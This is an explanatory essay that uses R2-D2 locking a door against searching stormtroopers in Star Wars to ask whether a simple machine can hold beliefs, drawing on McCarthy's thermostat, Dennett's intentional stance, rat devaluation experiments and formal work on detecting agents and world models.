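# Can a simple machine hold a belief? The droid behind the locked door

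## The scene at the door and what it means to believe something

In philosophy of mind, a belief is a state of taking something to be true. People have beliefs, and most people would credit a dog with a few. Philosophers still dispute whether a machine can have one, and how simple that machine could be. A short scene in *Star Wars* (1977) is a convenient test case. Two droids, as the film calls its robots, are hiding in the spaceport town of Mos Eisley. R2-D2, or Artoo, is squat and communicates in whistles and beeps. C-3PO, or Threepio, is tall and talkative, and translates for Artoo. Artoo is carrying stolen plans for the Death Star, an enemy battle station. Lucasfilm's caption to a still from the film, *move along move along*, describes the armoured stormtroopers in the town as "in search of the droids carrying the Death Star plans". A trooper tries the door they are hiding behind, finds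 it locked and moves on. Did the droid believe that the door would deter the searchers, and does their leaving show that it did?

In the script that Ballantine published as *Star Wars* (1979), four troopers are coming down an alley when Threepio says, "Lock the door, Artoo." One of them checks a "tightly locked door" and walks on. Threepio slides the door open a crack and peeks out, with Artoo barely visible behind, and a trooper tells the others, "It's secure. Move on to the next door." Artoo is the droid whose beliefs are in question, because it presumably locked the door, though no stage direction shows it doing so.

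An earlier version of the scene, in the revised fourth draft of *Star Wars* dated 15 March 1976, has the patrol, the locked door and the peek, but nobody orders the door locked and no trooper remarks on it. The March draft and the published script differ in the same way later, when the heroes leave the droids in a control room aboard the Death Star and Threepio asks what to do if someone discovers them. In the draft, the pilot Han Solo tells them to hope that the searchers have no blasters. In the published script, Luke Skywalker, the droids' owner, first says "Lock the door!"

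The published script has the earlier date, 15 January 1976, but some of it must have been written later. Its opening text tells of the stolen plans and of Princess Leia racing home with them. The University of Illinois Library's *Other Changes*, a list of differences between the shooting script and the film, traces that material to a rewrite after Lucas showed the film to friends in February 1977. Somebody probably revised the published text to match the finished film, and the order to lock the door may well have been a late addition too. The order matters to the puzzle because it gives Artoo a reason to lock the door that has nothing to do with searchers. A machine that merely obeys would do the same, as would machines of several other designs. Without the order, a viewer has to guess who locked the door and why.

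Lucas wrote both droids as characters, and few viewers doubt that Artoo has a mind. It sets off on a secret mission, swears at Threepio in beeps and plays a board game against Chewbacca. The philosophical question is what the scene at the door would show about a machine if its author had not already settled whether it had a mind. Taken alone, the scene shows only an order, a lock closing and a patrol going past.

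### Belief, content and expectation

The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be the case, such as that the door is locked. Different attitudes can have the same content. Artoo might believe that the door is locked, while Threepio only hopes that it is.

Beliefs also help guide action, together with desires. A droid that believes the door is locked will stay where it is if it wants to hide, but will reach for the bolt if it wants to leave. Someone who sees only the act therefore has to guess both the belief and the desire, and a different pair might explain the act just as well.

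Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If Threepio believes the door is locked but it is open, Threepio is mistaken and should revise the belief. If Threepio wants the door locked but it is open, there is no mistake, and Threepio should lock the door.

Knowledge requires more than belief. What someone knows has to be true, and most philosophers add that the person must not be right by luck. Suppose an indicator inside Artoo has been stuck on "locked" for a week, and tonight the door happens to be locked. If Artoo has beliefs at all, it now has a true belief about the door, but few philosophers would call that belief knowledge.

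Something can contain information without believing it. A printed tide table correctly gives the time of high water for every day of the year, but it has no beliefs. The Death Star plans in Artoo's memory may be accurate in every detail, but Artoo could store them without believing anything about what they show, just as a courier can carry a sealed envelope without having any opinion about its contents.

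An expectation is a belief, or something like a belief, about what will happen. The belief that the door is locked is about the present, but the belief that the trooper will walk past is an expectation, and it will prove right or wrong within a minute or so. The definition includes states that are only like beliefs because a simple machine might have crude anticipations even if it had no full beliefs.

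Someone can believe something without thinking about it at the time. A sleeping harbour master still believes that the tide turns at six. So we have little reason to deny that Artoo has a belief just because the droid shows no sign of thinking before the lock closes.

### Whose prediction was correct?

The simplest argument for crediting Artoo with a belief is that the prediction was correct, so there must have been a belief behind it. But "correct prediction" can mean two quite different things here.

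One is the machine's prediction. Something in Artoo anticipated that the searchers would pass by, and they did. The other is the observer's prediction. A viewer supposes that Artoo wants to stay hidden and believes that a locked door will help, forecasts on that basis that Artoo will lock the door, and turns out to be right. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this way of forecasting the intentional stance.)

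The trooper leaving would confirm the machine's prediction, if it made one, but the observer's prediction only required the lock to close, so it would have been right even if the trooper had blasted the door open a moment later.

An observer's success in predicting a machine's behavior doesn't guarantee that the machine itself predicts well, or vice versa. A viewer who reads the scene as an attempt to hide will correctly predict what Artoo does, even if Artoo was only obeying Threepio and anticipated nothing. Now imagine a computer at the troopers' headquarters that accurately predicts which houses a patrol will enter and writes the results to a file that nobody opens. An observer who supposed that the computer wanted to help fugitives would wrongly expect it to send them a warning.

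The outcome also doesn't show that Artoo predicted what the trooper would do. The trooper walks on whether or not anything in Artoo anticipated it, so his walking on shows only that such a prediction would have been right. To find out whether Artoo made one, someone would have to look at how Artoo works, or at what it does when circumstances change.

### Being right is neither necessary nor sufficient

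Beliefs can be false, as a scene in the film shows shortly before the droids hide. Troopers stop Luke's party on the way into Mos Eisley, and Ben Kenobi, an old knight who can influence other minds, tells one of them that these are not the droids they are looking for. The trooper repeats the words and lets the party go. He is wrong, because these are the droids he is looking for. Unless Ben has controlled only his speech, the trooper believes what he says, and this false belief explains why he lets them through.

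The same goes for locks. Troopers charge into the Death Star control room while the two droids are hiding there, as Xofer (2004) pointed out on the website Movie Mistakes. Suppose that Artoo had locked that door, as Luke advised, and had believed that the lock would keep everybody out. The belief would have been false, but still a belief. Otherwise, whether Artoo believed anything would depend on how well the searchers were armed. If Artoo is a believer in the Mos Eisley scene, whatever makes it one must already have been in place when the trooper reached the door.

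So being right is not necessary for belief, and the tide table shows that it is not sufficient either. The table is right about every high water in the year, but we are not tempted to say that it believes what it contains. Nor does a misprint give it a false belief, though a captain who relies on the misprint will form one. Greater accuracy would not give the table beliefs, even if it were correct to the second for every port on Earth.

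It is harder to say what the table lacks. It does not use its figures, does not revise them when a storm holds the water back, and has no goals. An engineer could remedy part of this by connecting an electronic version of the table to a harbour gate, so that the gate opens at high water. The figures would then guide something like action. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether the combined device believes that the tide is high, and their answers will depend on what they thought the paper version lacked.

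### Three things the droid might believe

Anyone who credits Artoo with a belief at the door also has to say what the belief is about. There are at least three candidates for its content:

- the door is locked;
- the searchers will not come in;
- the searchers will conclude that nobody is inside.

Whether the door is locked depends on the bolt. A droid with a sensor on the bolt could have good evidence that the door is locked, and it could believe this just as well if no one were in the street.

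The expectation that the searchers will not come in can be wrong even if the door stays locked, which is the point of Han's remark about blasters. It can also be right when the door is unlocked, if the trooper doesn't try the handle. To form this expectation, Artoo would need some grasp of how searchers behave, though this might be no more than a rule that patrols leave locked doors alone.

A belief that the troopers will conclude nobody is inside has a different sort of content, because it concerns someone else's mind. It is a second-order belief, a belief about what someone believes. To hold it, Artoo would have to take the troopers to be creatures that form beliefs, and expect them to form a false one. Artoo could expect them to walk past without thinking about their beliefs at all, much as a farmer expects cows to shelter from the rain without wondering what they think.

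The difference could show in behaviour. If Artoo is relying on more than the bolt, and counting on the troopers to think the place is empty, it has reason to keep quiet. It might even worry that a door bolted from the inside suggests somebody is there. In the published script, Threepio slides the door open before the trooper has finished giving his orders, which does not suggest much concern about what the trooper might conclude.

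The trooper's conclusion is also unclear. "It's secure" might mean that the building is empty, or only that the door is locked and his orders require nothing more. He walks away in either case, but if he means only that the door is locked, then expecting him to stay out was correct and expecting him to think the building was empty was mistaken. The word "deter" covers both possibilities. Soldiers with blasters can get through a locked door, so a lock deters them by affecting their choice, which it can do without persuading them that nobody is home.

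### Four accounts of belief

Four philosophical accounts of what it is to believe something differ over what Artoo would need.

According to interpretationism, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that are well interpreted by ascribing beliefs. If the best way to make sense of Artoo's behaviour over a long enough period is to suppose that it thinks the lock will keep the troopers out, then it does think so. On this view, nothing an engineer could discover about its circuits would show otherwise.

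Dispositionalists say that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and perhaps feel as a believer of it would. On this view, believing that the door is locked partly means being disposed to look for another exit when you want to leave, and to be surprised if the door swings open. You can have these dispositions even if neither situation ever arises, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

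According to functionalism, whether a state is a belief depends on what causes it, how it combines with other inner states and what behaviour it produces. Suppose that the bolt closing puts Artoo into a certain state, and that this state, together with a desire to hide, keeps Artoo where it is. If the state had enough other connections of the right kind, it would be a belief that the door is locked, whatever Artoo is made of.

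Representationalists, many of whom are also functionalists, hold that a believer must have an inner representation with the right content and must use it as beliefs are used, for instance to draw conclusions and make plans. The representation might be a stored sentence, a map or a pattern of electrical activity. The Death Star plans in Artoo's memory are also representations, but if Artoo only carries them, a representationalist has no reason to count them among its beliefs.

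## Four droids that would all lock the door

A droid could lock the door in Mos Eisley for several reasons, some of which involve no prediction. The four designs below would all lock it. The designs and their numbers are illustrative and come from neither the film nor the literature.

The reflex droid follows a rule that an engineer wrote: if someone is chasing you and you are near a door, lock it. Nothing in the droid concerns what happens after the lock closes.

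The habit droid had no such rule when it left the factory. It tried various things in past chases, and whenever it got away, it became more likely to do the same thing in the same situation again. Locking doors often came before an escape, so a chase and a nearby door now set off locking. The droid stores the strength of this tendency and no record of what locking leads to. (Simulated hide-and-seek players have also learned from rewards to block doorways.)

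The planner has a forward model, which computes what would follow from an action before the droid acts. The model covers doors, bolts and patrol movements. The planner calculates how likely the searchers are to come in if it locks the door and if it doesn't, then picks the action with the smaller expected loss. Real robots have had forward models since Shakey, around 1970.

The mind-reader's forward model also covers what the searchers will conclude. It computes that a trooper who finds the door locked will probably think the place is empty, and that a trooper who thinks so will leave. Of the four droids, only the mind-reader has anything like a second-order belief.

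### Locking the door while expecting the searchers to come in

Suppose the planner puts the chance that the searchers come in at 0.1 if the door is locked and 0.8 if it is unlocked. Capture costs 100, in whatever units the droid uses for harm, and locking costs 5, because the bolt is noisy. The expected losses are:

- locking: 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 15
- not locking: 0.8 × 100 = 80

So the planner locks the door, and it is natural to say that it expects the lock to keep the searchers out.

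If the planner knows that these troopers often kick doors in, it might put the chance of entry through a locked door at 0.7, with the other numbers unchanged. Locking then has an expected loss of 75, and not locking still has 80, so the planner locks the door again, although it thinks the searchers will probably come in. People do the same when they lock a bicycle on a street where most bicycles get stolen.

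In general, let *p* be the chance of entry if the door is locked, *q* the chance if it is unlocked, *C* the cost of capture and *k* the cost of locking. Locking is better when *pC* + *k* < *qC*, which is the same as

*q* − *p* > *k*/*C*.

With the costs above, *k*/*C* is 0.05. An observer who knows these costs and how the droid chooses can therefore infer that the droid thinks locking cuts the chance of entry by more than five percentage points. The observer can't infer how high the droid thinks the chance remains. A droid that put the chance of entry at 0.9 with the door locked and 0.99 with it unlocked would also lock it.

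A droid can lock the door without expecting the lock to hold, and it can also trust the lock completely but not use it. A droid might be certain that a lock would keep everybody out, but think the searchers have only a 4% chance of trying this building. Its expected loss would be 5 if it locked the door and 4 if it didn't, so it leaves the door unlocked.

Usually the observer doesn't know the penalties either. Suppose that Artoo minds disobeying Threepio, and that ignoring the order to lock the door carries a penalty of 10. Then locking is the better choice whenever *q* − *p* is greater than −0.05, which includes the case where Artoo thinks the lock makes no difference. So the observer can't tell from the act alone what Artoo believes, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

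Giving the droid more choices narrows down the explanations for its behavior. Suppose the room has a drain through which the droid could certainly escape, but with water damage that counts as a loss of 30. Once the door is locked, a planner that puts the chance of entry at 0.1 expects to lose 10 by staying, so it stays. At 0.7 it expects to lose 70, so it takes the drain. An experimenter who knew how much the droid would lose by being captured could vary the water damage, note where the droid switched, and calculate the chance it assigns to entry.

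### Why the scene favours none of the designs

A viewer who has no idea which droid is behind the door might start with 25% on each design. Using Bayes' rule, the viewer then multiplies each design's probability by how likely the observed events would be under that design, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose each droid does what its design dictates 95% of the time and the opposite the other 5%. Each of the four then had a 95% chance of locking the door. The chance that the searchers pass a locked door, say 90%, depends on the searchers and is the same whichever droid is inside. If each design starts at 25%, the product is 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.214, for all four, and rescaling returns each to 25%. Watching the same scene a hundred times would make no difference. A viewer who started with 70% on the reflex droid, because it is the simplest, would also finish with 70%.

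Behaviour can be much more informative when it consists of many choices. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applied Bayes' rule to a simulated triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The paper compared two kinds of description, starting with even odds. A "device" picks each move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, while an "agent" heads for one of the balloons, with some errors. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was overwhelmingly more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability of the device description fell to about one in a thousand. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classed as a device, although an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

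Orseau and colleagues use "agent" to describe behaviour, so a high score does not mean that the triangle contains a forward model. They note that a system can be naturally described in terms of goals even if it only reacts. One example they give is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two objections to this approach, and both apply to the droids at the door. A single yes-or-no decision leaves hardly any behaviour to describe economically. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it may treat accidental success as agency, as with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

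One proposed test is to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time, so the mouse goes right. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had a chance to find this out, it would go left. The rock, by contrast, would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

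The reflex droid fails this test, but the engineer who built it might pass. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent. The thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. An engineer who knew that troopers ignore locks would not have given the reflex droid its rule. So the locked door may well result from a correct prediction that the engineer made years earlier.

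### Changing the circumstances

An observer can tell the four designs apart only in circumstances where they would act differently. The table gives the original scene and four variations.

| Design | Original scene | Droid learns that the searchers carry a key | A trooper saw it go in | Droid now wants to be found | Troopers broke through its last fifty locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex droid | locks | locks | locks | locks | locks |
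| Habit droid | locks | locks | locks | locks | leaves unlocked |
| Planner | locks | leaves unlocked | locks | leaves unlocked | leaves unlocked |
| Mind-reader | locks | leaves unlocked | leaves unlocked | leaves unlocked | leaves unlocked |

If the searchers have a key, the chance of entry is 0.8 whether or not the door is locked, so the expected loss is 85 with locking and 80 without. Once they learn about the key, the planner and the mind-reader leave the door unlocked. The reflex droid still locks it, and so does the habit droid, at least until it has been through some chases in which locking failed.

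The trooper who saw the droid go in makes a difference only to the mind-reader. A trooper who knows that a droid is inside won't take a locked door as a sign that the place is empty. The mind-reader might now put the chance of entry at 0.98 with the lock and 1 without it, a difference too small to justify locking the door. The planner's model doesn't include what troopers know, so the planner still relies on their habit of leaving locked doors alone.

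Suppose the droid hears about the key and leaves the door unlocked. With the 5% error rate, that was 95% likely for the planner and the mind-reader, and 5% likely for the other two. The probability that the droid has one of the two model-based designs goes from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%.

The planner and the mind-reader are still level, at 47.5% each. On another occasion, a trooper without a key sees the droid go in. If it leaves the door unlocked again, the mind-reader rises to about 94% and the planner drops to 5%. If it locks the door, the planner rises to about 86%. (This treats errors on different occasions as independent. A droid with a jammed bolt would break that assumption.)

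A droid that ignores the key might still have a forward model, just a bad one. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay by the blogger Yvain, describes a robot that fires a laser at anything its camera registers as blue. It seems to be ridding the world of blue things until someone projects a blue hologram in front of it, and it keeps shooting at the hologram but never at the grey projector. Yvain concludes that the robot never had the goal of removing blue things and was only executing its program. In the comments, Wei Dai imagines a robot that behaves the same way but models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and predicts that every blue cell it shoots will change colour. Similarly, a planner whose model left out keys would lock the door in vain, and would look just like the reflex droid.

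### How psychologists separated habits from plans

Psychologists had the same problem with rats. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants food and expects pressing to produce it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. In 1985 the psychologist Anthony Dickinson described a way to decide between these explanations. The experimenter changes the value of the food without giving the rat any further experience of what pressing does. The pressing is goal-directed if the rat presses less once it no longer wants the food, and a habit if it carries on regardless.

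Adams and Dickinson had already run such a test in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually create an aversion by making the animal ill after it eats. When the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

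The free food made it possible to rule out a general loss of appetite as the explanation for the difference. Both groups had acquired an aversion to a food, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in whether the food they now disliked was the one that pressing had produced.

The lever had to produce nothing in the final test because even an animal pressing out of habit would learn to stop if pressing kept bringing it disgusting food. In an experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to their pellets pressed as much as controls while no pellets came, which suggests a habit. They pressed less than controls once pressing produced pellets again. The news that the searchers have a key must likewise reach the droid in some way other than by getting caught behind locked doors.

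The same act can change from one kind to the other. Dickinson reported that devaluing the food made rats press less after limited training but not after extended training. He attributed this less to the amount of practice than to well-trained rats pressing so steadily that they no longer experience how pressing more or less changes what they get.

Other experiments confirm that practice alone isn't enough to form a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could press for food only while a tone was playing. Their pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewards, although other procedures had produced habits after about 360. In another experiment, rats that earned food during every tone developed a habit, while those that earned it during only half the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop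 attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. Habits have proved harder to produce in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts to produce them in healthy volunteers by overtraining.

If droids learned as these rats do, a droid that had always kept searchers out by locking the door would be a strong candidate for the habit design. Its perfect record would be some reason to doubt that it was predicting anything when it locked the door.

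The designs are not mutually exclusive. The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote a later passage in which Dickinson recalls that some pressing continued after devaluation, even in rats whose pressing was mostly goal-directed, and that he and his colleagues attributed this remaining pressing to habit. A droid might likewise lock doors partly from habit and partly because it foresees what will happen.

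### A more elaborate reflex

Devaluation changes what the animal wants, whereas the key changes what an action will achieve, and a droid could cope with the first kind of change but not the second. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of research on prediction in brains and machines, discusses a type of learner that falls between habit and planning. It stores a forecast of where its actions tend to lead in the long run instead of working this out step by step each time. A droid of this type would store the forecast that searchers stay out after it locks a door. It would stop locking doors at once if it decided to surrender, but if it learned of the key, it would keep locking them until experience corrected the forecast. It arguably has an expectation about the searchers, though no forward model in the strict sense.

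This fifth droid illustrates a more general objection, that a sufficiently elaborate reflex could pass any finite list of tests. An engineer who had seen the table could extend the reflex droid's rule to read "unless you have heard about a key, or a trooper saw you go in, or you want to be found". The extended droid would behave like the mind-reader in each of those cases without computing what anyone will do. Every result on the list would be as likely from the extended droid as from the mind-reader, so by Bayes' rule, no number of passes would make the mind-reader more probable relative to the extended droid.

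Something similar has happened in laboratory studies of planning. In a common experiment, the two-step task, the subject chooses between actions A and B. A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but sometimes the reverse happens, and either state may then deliver a reward. Suppose the subject chooses A but lands in *b* and gets a reward. A simple habit learner will choose A again because A was just rewarded, while a planner will switch to B because B usually leads to *b*. Experimenters have therefore taken this switching as a sign of planning.

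Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated an agent that had learned a fixed response to each outcome of the last round, such as choosing A after a reward in *a*. It never considered where its actions would lead, but the standard analyses classified it as a planner. It also earned more than the simple habit learner, so an animal with enough practice would have a reason to learn the same strategy.

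How damaging this is depends on the account of belief. For a dispositionalist, an elaborate reflex that would do the right thing in every relevant case already has much of what belief requires, while for a representationalist, whether the droid believes anything depends on what is going on inside it.

The tests are still useful despite this objection. The droid that left the door unlocked when it heard about the key almost certainly doesn't have the original one-line reflex. Each further test it passes also lengthens the reflex that would be needed to imitate a planner. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and the engineer might need to write a separate line for each combination, whereas a forward model can work out the answer from the twenty facts.

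It also matters whether the engineer could foresee the tests. A reflex that responded at random to ten unforeseen yes-or-no situations would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries. Passing surprise tests is therefore strong evidence that a droid isn't running on a reflex tailored to a known list. It doesn't rule out a table that already holds the right answer for every situation, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine that used one would believe anything.

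There is even a proof that broad competence requires information about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* steps, with a failure rate no more than a fraction δ worse than the best possible. They show how to recover the probabilities that govern the agent's world from its choices alone, by offering it goals that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways and noting which way it takes. (The choice between staying put and taking the drain works on a similar principle.) If the true chance of some outcome is *P*, the error in the recovered value is at most

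√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent always does as well as possible and the true probability is 0.1, its choices on goals of up to 19 steps are enough to estimate that probability to within 0.1. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes goals of up to 1,801 steps. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at goals it must reach with its next action, nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from its choices, even if it chooses perfectly. A droid that does nothing but lock doors when chased is much closer to this case.

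The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world and can get from any state to any other. The second assumption is unrealistic for a droid that troopers might melt down, because it couldn't return to its earlier state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world. Both results concern information that an observer could extract from the agent's choices as a whole. They don't establish whether the agent computes the consequences of an action before taking it, as the planner does.

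Finding that out would mean opening the droid up. Schulz and Scheuber similarly argue that in machine versions of the devaluation experiment, behaviour alone reveals little, because a machine can solve such simple tasks in many ways. They propose switching off a trained agent's direct pathway from cue to response and checking whether the agent then stops working for a reward that has become worthless. They add that this is possible only if the habitual and goal-directed parts can be separated.

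An engineer could try something similar on the droid by disabling whatever part seems to predict what the searchers will do. A planner could then no longer respond sensibly to news about keys, or make any other adjustment that relied on the forward model. In an elaborate reflex, the engineer might find only separate lines of code to delete, each affecting the one situation it was written for.

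## The thermostat with three beliefs

Opening the droid up might show how it works, but on some views we can ascribe beliefs to even a very simple machine without looking inside. The standard example is a thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy credited it with three beliefs: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is all right.

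McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, admitted that the thermostat example was partly a provocation, but he meant the claim. He distinguished between whether it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and whether it is useful. It is legitimate if the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it. He thought that beliefs are easiest to ascribe to machines whose workings we know, such as thermostats, but that ascribing them is most useful when we know very little about how a machine works.

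A programmer with the complete listing of a program could in principle predict everything it does without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gave six reasons to mention them anyway. The programmer often can't observe the program's state, and a full simulation might be a billion times too slow. Describing a program's beliefs can support general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would establish, and the description is often easier to follow than the listing. It also tends to match what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging, and it may be the best way to express how two programs differ.

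One of his examples was a time-sharing system, which divides a computer's time among many users. If the system won't run a user's program, the user might guess that it believes he has used up his quota or has just had a turn. People can often test such guesses while knowing little about how the system works.

### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He matched the three beliefs to the thermostat's states in the obvious way and gave it one goal, that the room should be all right. The thermostat has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. Nor do we have to say that it understands the concept of "too cold", since the words in "the room is too cold" belong to our language, not the thermostat's.

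The thermostat can be wrong. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and will make the bed too cold. An owner who reads this knows what to expect and how to prevent it.

When the upstairs of his house got too hot, McCarthy looked for a false belief that would explain it. The upstairs thermostat might have believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it had failed. A droid that sends a signal to a bolt but has no sensor there would be in the same position. It could try to lock the door without having any belief about whether the door was locked.

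If somebody cut the wires between the thermostat and the furnace, McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this might well help a repairer. He conceded that the benefit is modest, since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. Beliefs are more useful for thinking about thermostats in general, because the same three fit a thermostat with a bending metal strip and one with an electronic sensor.

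### Defining belief for a machine

McCarthy blamed much of philosophers' trouble defining belief on the weak kinds of definition they used, and he proposed two more. One is definition relative to an approximate theory. A detailed theory of the thermostat would cover the temperature of every part and the current in every wire. An approximate theory might cover only what the thermostat believes, what its goal is and whether its wires are intact. Many detailed states correspond to a single state of the approximate theory. Others, such as those of a thermostat melting in a fire, correspond to none, so the approximate theory doesn't apply to them.

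Within the approximate theory, the message to the furnace depends on the three quantities:

message = *f*(belief, goal, wires).

We can now work out that the thermostat would have turned off the furnace if it had believed that the room was too hot. To do this, we change the belief and keep the goal and the wires as they are. The detailed theory has no single state we can use to check this, because the room might have been warmer or someone might have breathed on the sensor, and many other details would have differed between the two cases.

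McCarthy compared this with two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine what the rest of the world would have been like. McCarthy warned that a useful concept can seem to disappear if we try to define it in terms of the detailed states.

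McCarthy's other tool, second-order structural definition, is a way of judging whether someone has ascribed the right beliefs. For a single machine, an engineer can list which sentences it believes in which states. McCarthy wrote such a list as a predicate *B*(*s*, *p*), which is true when the machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. He thought it impossible to write a single predicate that works for every machine in every world, but we can still state criteria for a good one. He wrote these as β(*W*, *M*, *B*), which is true when *B* is a good account of the beliefs of machine *M* in world *W*. The definition is second-order because β is a condition on *B* itself. An account is good if it ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true.

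A good list of a machine's beliefs includes their obvious consequences. The beliefs are fairly consistent and change for sensible reasons, such as new observations. If the list also includes goals, the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve them. McCarthy also preferred lists that ascribe few beliefs and apply to a whole family of machines.

We can try this on three lists of beliefs for the thermostat. McCarthy's list passes, because the beliefs come from observation and lead to actions that suit the goal. A second list swaps "too hot" and "too cold". The thermostat would then believe the room was too hot whenever it was cold, and would respond by turning on the heat, which makes no sense if the goal is a comfortable room. A third list adds to McCarthy's, in every state, the belief that Wellington won at Waterloo. The extra belief explains nothing, so we should prefer the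 list without it. For the same reason, we should ascribe no beliefs to a stone that never changes or does anything.

If several lists are reasonably good, McCarthy ascribes only the beliefs that appear in all of them. He didn't expect good lists to differ radically for any system of practical interest, and compared the problem to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. The scene at the door is also short enough to allow more than one reasonable list. In one, Artoo believes that the searchers will stay out, and in another, only that Threepio wants the door locked. Under McCarthy's rule, we would need to see more of Artoo's behavior before ascribing either belief.

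### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you work it out from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will do what it was designed to do. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, predicting what it will do requires the physical stance.

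When you take the intentional stance, you treat a system as a rational agent. A viewer does this when predicting that Artoo will lock the door in order to hide. You work out what the system ought to believe, given where it is, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes. Dennett's rule is to ascribe belief in all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

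Dennett then makes a much stronger claim, that if the intentional stance lets us reliably predict a large amount of a thing's behaviour, that thing is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, having a particular belief means that the belief appears in the interpretation that best predicts your behaviour. This is a form of interpretationism, and it has to account for cases such as Ned Block's imaginary machine that answers everything from a stored table.

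The strategy can predict a thing's behaviour correctly without showing that it has beliefs. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett rejects this because we already knew that the lectern would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same objection applies to the reflex droid. Once we know its rule, we learn nothing new by adding that it expects locks to keep searchers out, and we would wrongly predict that news of a key would stop it.

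### Making the thermostat's beliefs about something

Dennett thinks that a plain thermostat cannot have even beliefs about the room and the boiler, because it has no concept of heat or boilers. With different attachments, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It can strictly believe only that some unspecified A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K.

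He then imagines improving it. The new thermostat has an eye that can recognise people huddled up and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. If it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it knows enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. These additions give the thermostat more ways to reach its belief-like states and more ways to act on them.

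The additions also make the thermostat harder to use for anything else. We could move the plain version to a water tank without changing its insides, but a machine that detects shivering people and buys fuel would not work there. Eventually we can't imagine it working anywhere else, and Dennett says that is when we call its states beliefs about heat and about this very room. Its surroundings also become harder to change without changing its state. A plain thermostat doesn't detect whether it is controlling a room or a tank, but the improved one would react to the difference.

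The same is true of the droids. An engineer could connect the reflex droid's chase signal to a valve instead of a bolt, and the rule would work as well as before. The planner's forward model, which represents doors, bolts and patrols, would be much harder to use for anything but escaping searchers.

Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the transition from a thermostat to a system that really represents its world. The thermostat has a very undemanding representation, and more elaborate machines have more demanding ones. Unlike representationalists, he thinks we can ascribe beliefs before finding inner representations. Once the intentional stance works on something, we try to interpret its inner states as representations, and only their role in regulating its behaviour could make them representations.

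### Ascribing beliefs as a kind of compression

Beliefs may seem less mysterious if we think of them as patterns. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) starts with pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, but the computer that printed the pictures spoiled some of the dots at random. Sending a picture one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody ever thinks of it.

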